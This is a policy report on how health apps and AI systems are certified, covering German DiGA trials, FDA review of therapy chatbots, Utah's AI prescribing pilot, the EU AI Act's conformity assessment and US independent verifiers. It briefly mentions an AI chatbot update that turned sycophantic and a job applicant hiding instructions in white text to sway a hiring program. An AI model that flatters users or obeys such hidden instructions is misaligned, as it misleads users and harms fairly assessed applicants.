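The maker then has to show a "positive healthcare effect", which can be either a medical benefit or an improvement in structures and processes that matters to patients. A medical benefit means better health, better quality of life, a shorter illness or longer survival. The rules list nine kinds of improvement in structures and processes, including easier access to care, better understanding of one's illness and less effort spent on treatment. An app that helped diabetics keep to their treatment plan could qualify this way even if their blood sugar stayed the same. Makers rarely try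 to show this second type of effect. Of the 29 main outcomes in the studies that Sippli and colleagues reviewed, 28 were medical benefits.

The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) has three months from receiving a complete application to check the evidence, data protection, ease of use and the app's ability to exchange data with other systems. BfArM's *What is a Digital Health Application (DiGA)?* gives the results up to December 3, 2025. Of 240 applications, makers had withdrawn 127, BfArM had rejected 28, and 12 were still under review. The other 73 had led to a listing, though BfArM later removed some of those apps. About a third of the applications no longer under review had succeeded, but a maker who withdraws can apply again.

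The maker of a class I or IIa app can ask for a provisional listing without full proof if there is preliminary evidence that the app works. The maker then has 12 months to supply the remaining proof, and BfArM can extend the deadline to 24 months. The listing becomes permanent if the proof arrives. Otherwise, BfArM should remove the app. Class IIb apps need full proof at the start.

The minimum standard for that proof is fairly low. BfArM's guidelines require a study that compares users with a group whose treatment reflects ordinary care. The study may look back at existing records, and the guidelines ask for a "sufficient" number of participants without specifying a number. A DiGA's maker chooses the comparator and the outcomes, and the price is not tied to the size of the benefit shown. German drug assessment is stricter on these points, because a public committee chooses the comparator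 and the outcomes in advance and the price depends on how much benefit the drug adds.

### What the approval studies found

Makers have gone well beyond the minimum. All 36 apps permanently listed at the time had been tested in randomised trials, according to Dietzel, writing in a journal from the research institute of the AOK health insurers. To assess the quality of such trials, Sippli and colleagues searched for the approval studies of the 33 apps permanently listed in March 2024. They found 23 studies covering 21 apps. The deadline for publishing had not yet passed for the other 12.

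All 23 studies were randomised. They had 56 to 1,245 participants, with an average of 321, and the average program lasted just under four months. Every study found a statistically significant benefit. The review's abstract calls the effects medium to large, although some individual results are smaller. The table gives five of the results in standard deviations (d).

| App | Condition | Participants | Effect (d) | Dropout with the app | Dropout without it |
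|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kranus Edera | Erectile dysfunction | 241 | 1.36 | 4% | 1% |
| Selfapy (version without a therapist) | Depression | 401 in three groups | 1.47 | 23% | 47% |
| deprexis, smaller trial | Depression | 163 | 0.57 | 22% | 14% |
| deprexis, larger trial | Depression | 1,013 | 0.39 | 22% | 21% |
| vorvida | Alcohol problems | 608 | 0.34 or 0.54, depending on the measure | 37% | 23% |

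The largest effect in the review, 1.79, came from the smallest trial, a 56-person test of an insomnia app. Small trials produce more extreme results by chance, so a certifier should put more weight on the larger deprexis trial than on the smaller one.

Sippli and colleagues then rated the risk of bias, which is the risk that a flaw in a study's design or conduct skewed its result. They rated this risk as high for the way 21 of the 23 studies measured outcomes. In nearly all of them, participants rated their own symptoms and knew whether they had the app. Asking people how they feel is a reasonable way to measure depression, but someone who has just spent three months on a course may want to believe it helped. Oviva Direkt, a weight-loss app, had stronger evidence on this point because researchers weighed the participants. Those with the app lost 2.9 kg more than those without it.

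People in most control groups got their usual care and were promised the app later, after five months on average. This design, called a waiting-list control, makes recruitment easier, but people who expect an app in a few months may put off looking for other help, which would make the app look more effective than it is.

Missing data created a high risk of bias in 15 studies. On average, 21.7% of participants with the app dropped out, compared with 11.8% of those without it. Suppose 100 people use an app, 70 of them improve by 10 points, and the other 30 quit because it does nothing for them. The average improvement is 7 points, but a researcher who counts only those who finished will report 10. If the control group improved by 5, the app will appear to add 5 points when it really adds 2. Statistical methods can correct for this only by making assumptions about the people who dropped out.

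A high risk of bias does not prove that the apps fail. Two earlier reviews also rated the risk as high overall but disagreed about particular aspects of the same studies, so these ratings depend partly on the reviewer. Still, *Assessing the Quality of Evidence Regarding Permanently Listed Digital Health Applications (DiGAs)* (Zapp, Mielitz and colleagues, 2026) found that the literature consistently identifies weaknesses in blinding, dropout and study design. The trials are good evidence that patients who get one of these apps report feeling better than patients who are waiting for it, but much weaker evidence about how much of that improvement the app's content causes.

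### The dispute over provisional listing

The insurers' main complaint is that they pay before anyone knows whether an app works. The GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of public health insurers, reports that only 14 of the 74 apps listed by the end of 2025 had proof of benefit when they were first listed. The other 60 were listed provisionally. Of these, 34 later became permanent (a fifth of them for a narrower use than the maker had wanted), BfArM removed 16, and 10 were still being tested.

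The makers' association describes the same apps as a success. Meskendahl and Bachmann (2026), in *DiGA-Report 2025*, write that nearly 70% of provisional apps later gained permanent listings. They divide the 34 successes by the 50 apps whose trial period had ended, which is a fair way to count. By the same count, about a third of the apps left the list after insurers had paid for them, though not all of these had failed a trial. As of June 2025, BfArM had removed 11 apps: six for lack of proof, one because its study could not be completed, and four at the maker's request.

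BVMed, which represents makers of medical technology, objected to the insurers' account in March 2026. It pointed out that even a provisional listing requires plausible signs of benefit, usually from data the maker has collected. It argued that trials are hard to finish within 12 months because BfArM's demands are sometimes unclear or very high and can differ from its published guide, and because overworked doctors have little time to help. It also noted that lawmakers created the fast route to get new treatments to patients sooner.

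The makers confuse use with benefit in some of their other claims. Their association, SVDGV (2025), wrote that nearly a million people in Germany had been able to benefit from the apps. That is roughly the number of times patients had activated an app, which doesn't show how many got better.

The regulator's president, Karl Broich, takes a position between the two. In a foreword to the makers' report, Broich praises the consistent use of randomised trials but cites the review by Sippli and colleagues and accepts that readers should check the reported effects for bias. Broich wants better evidence, more comparable studies and longer follow-up. In a second foreword, Ariel Stern and Lars Masanneck argue that standard trial methods often cannot answer the most important questions about software that changes and depends on its setting. They want new methods without lower standards. This is a sensible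 aim, but a new method would still have to deal with patients knowing which treatment they are getting.

The dispute is sharper because makers set their own prices for the first year and keep that year's income even if their app fails. First-year prices have ranged from €119 to €2,077 and now average €544, while the prices that insurers later negotiate average €227. A maker whose app fails has to repay only what it received from the thirteenth month onward. The GKV-Spitzenverband puts first-year payments for apps that later left the list at nearly €8 million.

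Repayment can also fail, and a lapse condition is weak if the certifier can't enforce it quickly. BfArM provisionally listed sinCephalea, an app for preventing migraines, in October 2022 and removed it two years later because it saw no proof of benefit. The maker sued, and a judge ordered BfArM to relist the app while the case continued, so insurers kept paying the maker's price of €690. The maker entered insolvency proceedings in February 2025, and the app left the list for good in January 2026, after a higher court's decision. The insurers now expect to lose most of the more than €10 million they may be owed.

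The insurers want to abolish provisional listing and pay only for apps with proof of benefit. This would stop them from paying for apps that don't work, but small companies would have to fund a trial before earning anything, and some useful apps would never appear. A low fixed price during the trial period would resolve most of the financial complaint and still let patients use the apps early. The AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (August 2026) called again for regulated prices and stricter proof of benefit.

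The label can mislead patients during the trial period. The GKV-Spitzenverband found makers of provisionally listed apps advertising "clinically confirmed effectiveness" before BfArM had finished assessing the benefit. Any certificate with a provisional stage would tempt companies to do the same, since most customers will notice the official listing and miss the word "provisional".

### Measuring success in use

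Since February 2026, Germany has also required makers to measure how their apps do in everyday use. Covington (2026), a law firm, sets out the rules. Makers of permanently listed apps have to collect three kinds of data for every quarter, starting with the third quarter of 2026:

- how long and how often patients use the app, and how many stop early
- how satisfied patients are, from a standard questionnaire
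- how patients rate their own health, also from a standard questionnaire

Patients can decline to answer the questionnaires. The first data are due at BfArM by April 15, 2027. BfArM will check whether the data are plausible and publish an app's results once the maker has reported usage data for at least 200 users in a quarter. A separate law requires at least 20% of each app's price to depend on performance, or about €45 at the average negotiated price of €227.

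This is post-market monitoring, which can reveal things that a trial cannot. If patients in the trial used an app for an hour a week and patients in ordinary care use it for ten minutes, the trial's result probably doesn't apply to them. The new rules make this comparison possible for future apps, because makers who apply for a permanent listing must now record usage in their trials too. A sudden fall in patients' ratings after an update would also be a useful warning.

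But the data have no control group, so they cannot show how much an app helps. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, and many would improve over the next three months anyway. Broich cites a registry of rheumatology patients in which 51% of users reported that their symptoms had improved. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many of them would have improved without an app.

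Voluntary questionnaires can also overstate an app's benefit. Suppose an app has 1,000 users and 200 of them reply, of whom 160 feel better. The maker can report an 80% success rate. But if only 30% of the 800 who didn't reply feel better, the rate among all users is 40%. Minutes of use are an even poorer guide, since people may use an insomnia app less once it helps them sleep.

Insurers and makers agree on little else, but both oppose the new rules. The GKV-Spitzenverband expects a lot of paperwork and no new knowledge for patients, doctors or insurers. It also objects that prices had to include a performance component from January 2026, more than a year before the first data are due. The Meskendahl and Bachmann report welcomes the aim of better quality but calls the burden disproportionate. Both are probably right that these figures are a weak basis for setting prices. Rewarding companies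 for minutes of use could even push them toward the kind of design that keeps people using companion chatbots.

### A therapy chatbot before the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which some people want to use as a model for regulating AI in general, has been working out what proof to require for therapy chatbots. It decides whether a product is a medical device mainly by its intended use, which is what the company responsible for it intends it to do, as shown by evidence such as its claims and design. An app sold to treat depression is a device, but one that encourages a healthy lifestyle without referring to any disease generally is not. Most mental-health apps are marketed as wellness products and have never been reviewed by the FDA.

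On November 6, 2025, the FDA consulted its outside advisers on digital health about mental-health devices that use generative AI. According to its briefing for the meeting, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices with AI, but none for mental health. It had also authorized fewer than 20 digital mental-health devices without AI. Most of these were available only by prescription, and each was for a specific condition, such as insomnia.

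The briefing describes a hypothetical patient with major depression who often bursts into tears and has repeatedly refused therapy, but is willing to try software. A doctor prescribes a large language model chatbot that imitates a conversation with a human therapist. The chatbot is for adults aged 22 or over who are not in therapy. The FDA asked its advisers what benefits and risks such a device would probably have, what evidence would show that the benefits outweighed the risks, how long researchers should follow patients, and whether benchmarks could replace some of the clinical evidence.

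The agency then made the case harder in stages. First, the company sells the chatbot without a prescription to people whom a doctor has already diagnosed. Next, the chatbot makes the diagnosis, with no doctor involved. Then it diagnoses and treats several conditions "related to sadness" in people who may have no disorder. Finally, the users include children and teenagers.

Each change removes something the original evidence relied on. Without a prescription, nobody has checked that the patient is suitable or will notice if they get worse. If the chatbot also makes the diagnosis, a trial has to test the diagnosis as well as the treatment, and a wrong diagnosis could lead to the wrong treatment. Once the users are simply people who feel sad, researchers no longer know whom to recruit or which scale to use. By that point the product is similar to a general chatbot that people talk to about their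 problems.

An earlier meeting of the same committee, in November 2024, had considered generative AI in medical devices more broadly. Its members wanted makers to report how often a device gives false information, how serious the errors are, and how much its answers vary when someone repeats a question. They thought strong monitoring after release would be especially important where a maker knows little about the underlying model because another company built it.

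### A placebo for a conversation

A drug trial can give the control group a pill that looks the same but has no active ingredient. The FDA wants a similar control for digital treatments because many people in mental-health trials improve on a placebo. It describes control apps that match the real one in appearance, ease of use, length of use and everything else except the therapeutic element.

The choice of control can greatly change the result. Suppose that in a three-group trial, depression scores fall by 6 points with a therapy chatbot, 5 with a sham chatbot and 2 on a waiting list, and that the standard deviation is 5 points. The last column assumes the usual 80% power.

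| Comparison | Difference | Effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot and waiting list | 4 points | 0.8 | 25 |
| Therapy chatbot and sham chatbot | 1 point | 0.2 | 393 |

Designing the sham chatbot is difficult because nobody knows exactly which part of a therapeutic conversation helps. It may be specific techniques, such as questioning a gloomy thought, or the feeling that someone is listening. A sham that talked warmly about hobbies would still seem to listen, so it might contain part of the treatment. If it were cold, participants would easily recognize that they were in the control group. The sham also can't be inert in an emergency, because it has to respond properly if a participant writes about suicide.

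A sham control also shows whether the therapeutic content matters, while a patient might want to know whether having the chatbot is better than not having it. That is the relevant comparison for the FDA's hypothetical patient, who has refused therapy and would otherwise receive ordinary care without it. If people feel better because they feel listened to, that is a real benefit. But if a free general chatbot provides the same benefit, insurers would have no reason to pay for the medical one. A general chatbot would therefore be a useful second comparator, and might also serve as a fairly good sham.

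Another option is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than an established one. The certifier has to decide in advance how much worse is acceptable. If the limit is d = 0.2 and the two treatments are equally good, the trial again needs about 393 people per group. Participants would still know whether they were talking to a person, but both groups would get a treatment they could expect to help.

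The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot compared it with a waiting list. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had built and trained on therapy dialogues. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others waited. Among those with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more in the Therabot group.

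This is much better evidence than a benchmark score, and the difference was still there four weeks after the main treatment period. But the trial cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of having a friendly chatbot to talk to. With about 105 people per group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.39 standard deviations or more, so a trial of the same size against a good sham could easily miss a smaller effect.

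The researchers also supervised the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer. The trial therefore tested the chatbot with staff supervision and does not show that the chatbot would be safe without it.

### Changes agreed in advance

An authorized chatbot would soon need updates, and the FDA normally requires a new application for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker can avoid repeated applications by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes so that the agency can approve them in advance. The FDA says it would look at how specifically the plan describes each change, what limits apply to automatic updates, how the maker will track performance, and how users will learn of a change.

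For the depression chatbot, a plan might let the maker add new exercises for sleep, or move to a newer version of the model if that version handles a fixed set of conversations about suicide at least as well as the old one. It might exclude adding a new condition or a younger age group. The maker would then know before it started work which updates needed a new review.

Such a plan works best when a short test can show that the change is harmless. For software that finds tumors in scans, the maker can run the new version on the same scans and count the errors. A change in a therapy chatbot's tone is easier to miss, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed. The plan also assumes that the maker controls the changes. The FDA notes that the general models under these products may not be medical devices and are meant to change quickly. A maker who rents a model would need a contract that keeps the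 old version available until the new one has passed testing.

### Utah's approval in stages

Utah is testing a different approach in a pilot described in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). Supervision is strict at first and loosens as an AI system treats more patients. Since October 5, 2026, the system, made by Nolla Health, has been able to write new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines, but a renewal repeats a doctor's earlier decision.

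A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each decision after the AI has made it, and from then on checks only a weekly sample. By the rule of three, if the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be acceptable for skin creams, but it would be far too high for insulin. Limiting the AI to a short list of treatments therefore protects patients as much as the reviews do.

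The reviews measure whether a physician agrees with the prescription, not whether the patient's skin improves. That gap is smaller than it seems because other researchers have already tested acne treatments on patients. If the AI picks the treatment a competent doctor would have picked, the patient should get about the same benefit. Nolla Health can therefore rely on existing evidence of benefit and only has to prove that its system chooses accurately. The same reasoning would apply to any AI system that steers people toward a treatment already known to work, provided that they follow its advice, which the British study of medical chatbots gives us reason to check.

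### What a general chatbot lacks

Certifiers in medicine start with a named condition, such as insomnia, and this limits what the maker can claim. The German listing for each app includes the diagnoses for which doctors can prescribe it. A general chatbot has no such list, and its maker usually has good reason not to write one, because claiming to treat a disease could legally make the chatbot a medical device.

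The condition also defines a group of patients to recruit from. Researchers testing an insomnia app can recruit a few hundred people who sleep badly and expect the results to apply to others like them. The users of a general chatbot include people with insomnia, students writing essays and people planning weddings. An average result across all of them would not describe any particular user, and testing each group separately would take thousands of trials.

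Medicine also has outcome scales that many researchers accept. Trials of depression apps mostly use one of a few standard questionnaires, which doctors developed and tested long before the apps existed, so an app maker cannot easily invent a scale that suits its product. Some uses of general chatbots have accepted measures too, such as exam grades for tutoring, but no comparable measure exists for advice about a career or a quarrel with a friend.

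Finally, a treatment has a beginning and an end. Most app prescriptions in Germany last 90 days, so researchers know when to measure the result, and a doctor can decide whether to continue. People use a general chatbot for years, for changing purposes, and usually nobody is responsible for checking whether it still helps them.

The health chatbot falls between these cases. The company could seek a certificate for advice about fever in children between three months and five years old. It could feasibly run a trial that compares the chatbot with a telephone nurse and measures how many children get the right level of care within a day, as judged by doctors who do not know which service the parents used. But parents would still ask the chatbot about rashes, vaccines and their own headaches, so the company would have to make it decline those questions or tell parents clearly which answers the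 certificate covered.

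## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, applies the same requirements to systems as different as those that grade exams, score credit and rank job applicants, whereas certifiers in medicine usually judge one product for one condition. The Act's procedure is based on the EU's long-standing rules for selling toys, lifts and medical devices.

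### How the EU certifies products

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Under toy safety law, for example, a toy for children under three may not have parts small enough to choke on. The matching standard describes a small cylinder of fixed size, and a toy fails if any loose part fits inside it.

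A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards organisation writes at the Commission's request. The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a maker that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A maker can usually show compliance another way, but it then has to make the whole argument itself.

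After the assessment, the maker signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The mark is the maker's own statement that the product complies, though many shoppers probably take it for an official seal of approval. For riskier products, the maker may need a notified body, an organisation designated by an EU country, to check the product or the factory first. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes eight standard procedures, lettered A to H, from which lawmakers choose for most product laws. The procedures differ mainly in how much an outsider checks.

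### Which AI systems need an assessment

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because their use is on a list in the Act, and others because they are part of a product that already needs an outside assessment under another law. The table is based on the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces the Act's rules on who assesses what.

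| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as face identification or emotion recognition | The maker or a notified body, as the maker prefers, if the maker fully applies harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. Otherwise a notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education and credit | The maker |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the law on that product requires |

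The health chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but it would still be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. If the company sold it as a source of general information, its main duty under the Act would be to tell parents that they are talking to a machine.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, criticize how the Act decides whether the AI in a product is high-risk. The decision depends on how an older law classifies the product, and legislators wrote many of those laws with other dangers in mind. A product may count as low-risk because it cannot burn or crush anyone, even if AI has given it new ways to mislead people.

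### A program that ranks job applicants

Suppose the Colorado developer wants to sell EU employers its program, which ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay. Hiring is on the list, so the developer has to carry out its own assessment of the program. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, but this program does not qualify because it profiles people.

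The developer starts with risk management. It has to identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One such risk is that the system ranks mothers with gaps in their work history low, and the Act does not limit how much lower they may rank.

The training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors as possible. If all the records came from warehouses, the developer would have to consider whether they suit a hospital hiring nurses. The developer must also write technical documentation on the program's design, data, tests and limits, build in automatic logging, and give employers instructions.

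Human oversight means that a recruiter must be able to understand the program's limits, overrule a ranking and stop the program. The Act also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A recruiter who receives 400 applications and reads the top 20 can overrule the program but will rarely see a reason to do so.

The assessment consists of three checks, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*. The developer checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the program complies. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the program after sale match the documentation. It can then sign the declaration, add the CE mark and register the program in an EU database.

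After the sale, the developer must collect data on how the program performs and report serious incidents. The program needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the developer did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the program's compliance or alters its purpose, such as retraining it to choose whom to dismiss. If the program keeps learning in use, changes that the developer defined and documented at the start do not count, much like changes covered by the FDA's change control plans.

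### An "appropriate level" of accuracy

*Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but gives no number. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and makers to state in the instructions their system's accuracy and the metric they used. *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, adds that the level depends on the system's purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

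This leaves the developer of the ranking program much freedom. Suppose an employer hires 100 of 1,000 applicants, and 80 of the 100 still work there a year later. A program that predicted everyone would stay would have been correct for 80% of those hired, so the developer could truthfully declare an accuracy of 82% for a program that had learned almost nothing. Nobody can check the program's predictions about the 900 rejected applicants, some of whom would have stayed for years.

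The Act is a little more definite about robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness concerns errors and faults, such as a badly scanned CV, and cybersecurity concerns deliberate attacks, such as an applicant hiding instructions to the program in white text. But the Act requires only that systems be "as resilient as possible" to errors, which again sets no specific level. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

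Without a required level of accuracy to test against, compliance can turn into a check of whether documents exist. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a checklist from a German research institute, includes a yes-or-no item on whether a system's accuracy, error rates and limits are documented. A poor system with honest documentation would get the same "yes" as a good one. The documentation is still useful, because an employer who reads that a system is barely better than guessing can buy a different one.

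The Act does not require developers to show that their systems make anyone better off. The developer of a hiring program, for example, need not show that employers choose better staff with it than without it, or that applicants are considered more fairly. The Act protects people's health, safety and rights, so a useless but harmless program could pass. For its list of health apps, by contrast, Germany requires a positive effect on care as well as a CE mark.

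### Why standards committees got the details

Legislators had good reasons not to put numerical thresholds in the Act. An error rate that is tolerable in a program that sorts applications might be disastrous in one that controls a water supply, and a threshold that was demanding in 2024 would be far too lenient now. Standards are easier to revise than laws. The existing system also offered a way to avoid assessing the same product twice, an aim that Jacobs and colleagues trace to a Commission paper that predates the first draft of the Act. For example, a maker of medical devices can add the AI requirements to an assessment it already needs.

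The Act relies on self-assessment for most listed uses at first because, according to its preamble, professional certifiers had little experience with such systems. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to hiring and the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Critics reply that the legislators left the hardest part of the specification to unelected people. Deciding how accurate a hiring program must be also means deciding how many suitable applicants it may wrongly reject. Two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the AI standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work and that the public cannot find out who employs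 the experts.

The Commission replied that the work needs technical experts from industry. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That majority is only partly reassuring, because "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and the Commission has no official figures. Other interests have some influence, since an organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and the European consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group.

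The Commission has limited control over the standards. Seven of its officials observe the committee but cannot vote. Its checklist for finished standards requires reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and a trial review of the drafts in February 2025 found problems with the level of detail in their requirements. But if a standard satisfies the law and the Commission's request, the Commission cannot change its technical content. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of November 25, found no maladministration and described the Commission's review as meaningful, but urged the Commission to press for more openness.

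Open meetings would make the committee's choices easier to challenge, but the experts would still have to decide how many mistakes are too many or leave that decision to companies. If a standard only required each company to set and justify its own accuracy threshold, the developer of the ranking program would both choose the threshold and assess the program.

### Late standards and a postponed deadline

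The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations announced "exceptional" measures, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

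So far only one of the standards for the Act, EN 18286, has legal effect. It covers how a company organises its work on AI systems, and was published in the Official Journal on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development that month. In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity as out for public comment, while drafts on bias and data quality had not yet reached that stage. The developer of the ranking program can therefore rely on a harmonised standard for its quality management but not for its data or its accuracy.

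The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites delays in both the standards and the national arrangements for conformity assessment. To relieve the shortage of assessors, the law introduces a single application for bodies that also want to assess products under other EU laws. Notified bodies for such products may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from July 27, 2026. They will need a designation under the AI Act itself once that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin.

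The Omnibus mainly postponed the duties. Those for listed uses had been due to start on August 2, 2026, and will now start on December 2, 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will start on August 2, 2028. The European Parliament approved the change in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), says the delay is meant to ensure that "the necessary standards and support measures are in place".

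The delay is easy to defend from a company's point of view, since the company would otherwise have had to guess what "appropriate" means and risk a fine for guessing wrong. But people such as job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections, although laws on data protection and discrimination still apply. The delay also gives developers a reason to leave their systems unchanged. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a listed system that is on the market before December 2, 2027 becomes subject to the requirements only if its maker substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A developer that sold its program to private employers in November 2027 could therefore avoid an assessment by not making a major update, even one that would make the program fairer.

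### A certificate for the company is not one for the product

Companies that want something to show customers in the meantime can get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for procedures for managing AI. The developer's procedure might be to test each new version of the ranking program for bias, record the result and have a manager approve the release. If a manager approves a version that ranks mothers low and records the reasons, the company may have followed its procedure, and its certificate would remain valid even though the program is unfair.

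ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy the Act's requirement for quality management. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, partly because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. In the Act, risk means the probability and severity of harm. ISO's management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and a company's objectives may include protecting its reputation or profits.

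EN 18286 was written for the Act, so it avoids this mismatch, but it is also a standard for organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite of standards, and a company that follows it still has to show that each high-risk product meets the Act's requirements on data, oversight and accuracy.

### Certifying a system that reads faces

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify a real system without waiting for the standards. The system was the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a camera captures the viewer's face and the film changes with the emotion the software detects. They took their criteria from the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a long questionnaire on six qualities: fairness, autonomy and control,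 transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

The researchers rebuilt the software because the original had failed an earlier attempt and nobody was maintaining it. The new version sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy. Tests then showed that its average confidence in its answers was only 27%, barely above the 25% that would indicate no preference. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its confidence, was 1.38, close to the maximum for four options of ln 4, or about 1.39.

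The researchers also found that they could not check fairness, because the images came with no information about age, sex or race. They used software to estimate these for each face, added a third collection of images and trained a larger model. They then assessed this model and concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness.

| What they measured | Result | What they had to judge |
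|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.2% | Whether a minimum of 60% is high enough |
| Accuracy by sex | 69.8% for women, 66.2% for men | Whether a gap of 3.6 points is acceptable |
| Accuracy by race | Nearly 70% for Caucasian, 67% for Asian and 62% for African-American faces | Whether a gap of 7.9 points is acceptable |
| Accuracy by age | 45.6% for people aged 70 or over, above 68% for everyone else | Whether the system has to work for older people |
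| Accuracy on blurred images | 54.9% | Whether the installation can avoid blurred images |

Anyone with the images and the model could repeat the measurements, and the researchers published their code. The judgments are much harder to check. A minimum of 60% is well above guessing, but nothing about an art installation makes it a better choice than 50% or 75%. The results for older people and for blurred images fall below the minimum. The researchers accepted the gap for older people because they could not find more training images and this group is not the installation's main audience. They add that the gap would have to be closed before the system could be certified for other settings.

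They also counted the rise in average confidence, from 27% to 78.7%, as a gain in reliability. But a developer can raise a model's confidence without changing any of its answers. If 78.7% is the average over all the test faces, the new model is overconfident by about 10 points. The accuracy figures measure only how often the model matches reference answers about what a face appears to express, and a viewer who looks calm may be frightened.

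Autischer and colleagues do not present the result as legal compliance. They assessed their own system and left out four of the six qualities, partly for lack of time. Emotion recognition falls under biometrics, where a maker may assess its own system only if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. The standards are mostly unfinished, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to write substitutes at that stage. A maker in their position would therefore need a notified body once the duties apply.

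The exercise improved the software and showed how much an assessor can miss by only reading documents. The accuracy reported in the original documentation had looked acceptable, and the researchers discovered the model's low confidence only when they ran it. The developer of the ranking program will rely mainly on its own technical documentation to assess the program, so it could easily overlook a fault it never thought to test for.

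## Independent evaluators and their independence

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of the ranking program assesses its own product. American lawmakers spent much of 2026 on a different arrangement, in which an outside independent verification organization (IVO) does the assessing. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted the idea for two years, describes its basic form in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government sets the outcomes AI systems must achieve, and competing licensed organizations test whether they do. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass get a mark of trust and more certainty about their legal position.

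A state might require the health chatbot to tell parents to call an ambulance if they describe signs of meningitis. One IVO might test this with actors and another with records of old calls to a nurse. If one method turned out to miss dangerous answers, the state could withdraw that IVO's license without rewriting the law.

Fathom argues that government shouldn't do the testing itself because it can't keep up with the technology, and that industry can't be trusted to "grade its own homework". These are good reasons to bring in outside experts, but they don't show that experts who compete for companies' business will be strict. Fathom takes no corporate donations, which protects its own independence but not that of the organizations it wants states to license.

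### The state laws of 2026

Four states passed laws on outside evaluation in 2026, and only Illinois requires any developer to undergo it.

| Measure | Who is covered | What the outsider assesses | Is the assessment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want the state to designate them as IVOs | The risks of an AI system, and the controls a company needs to obey state law | No |
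| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells audits of those controls | The same controls | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
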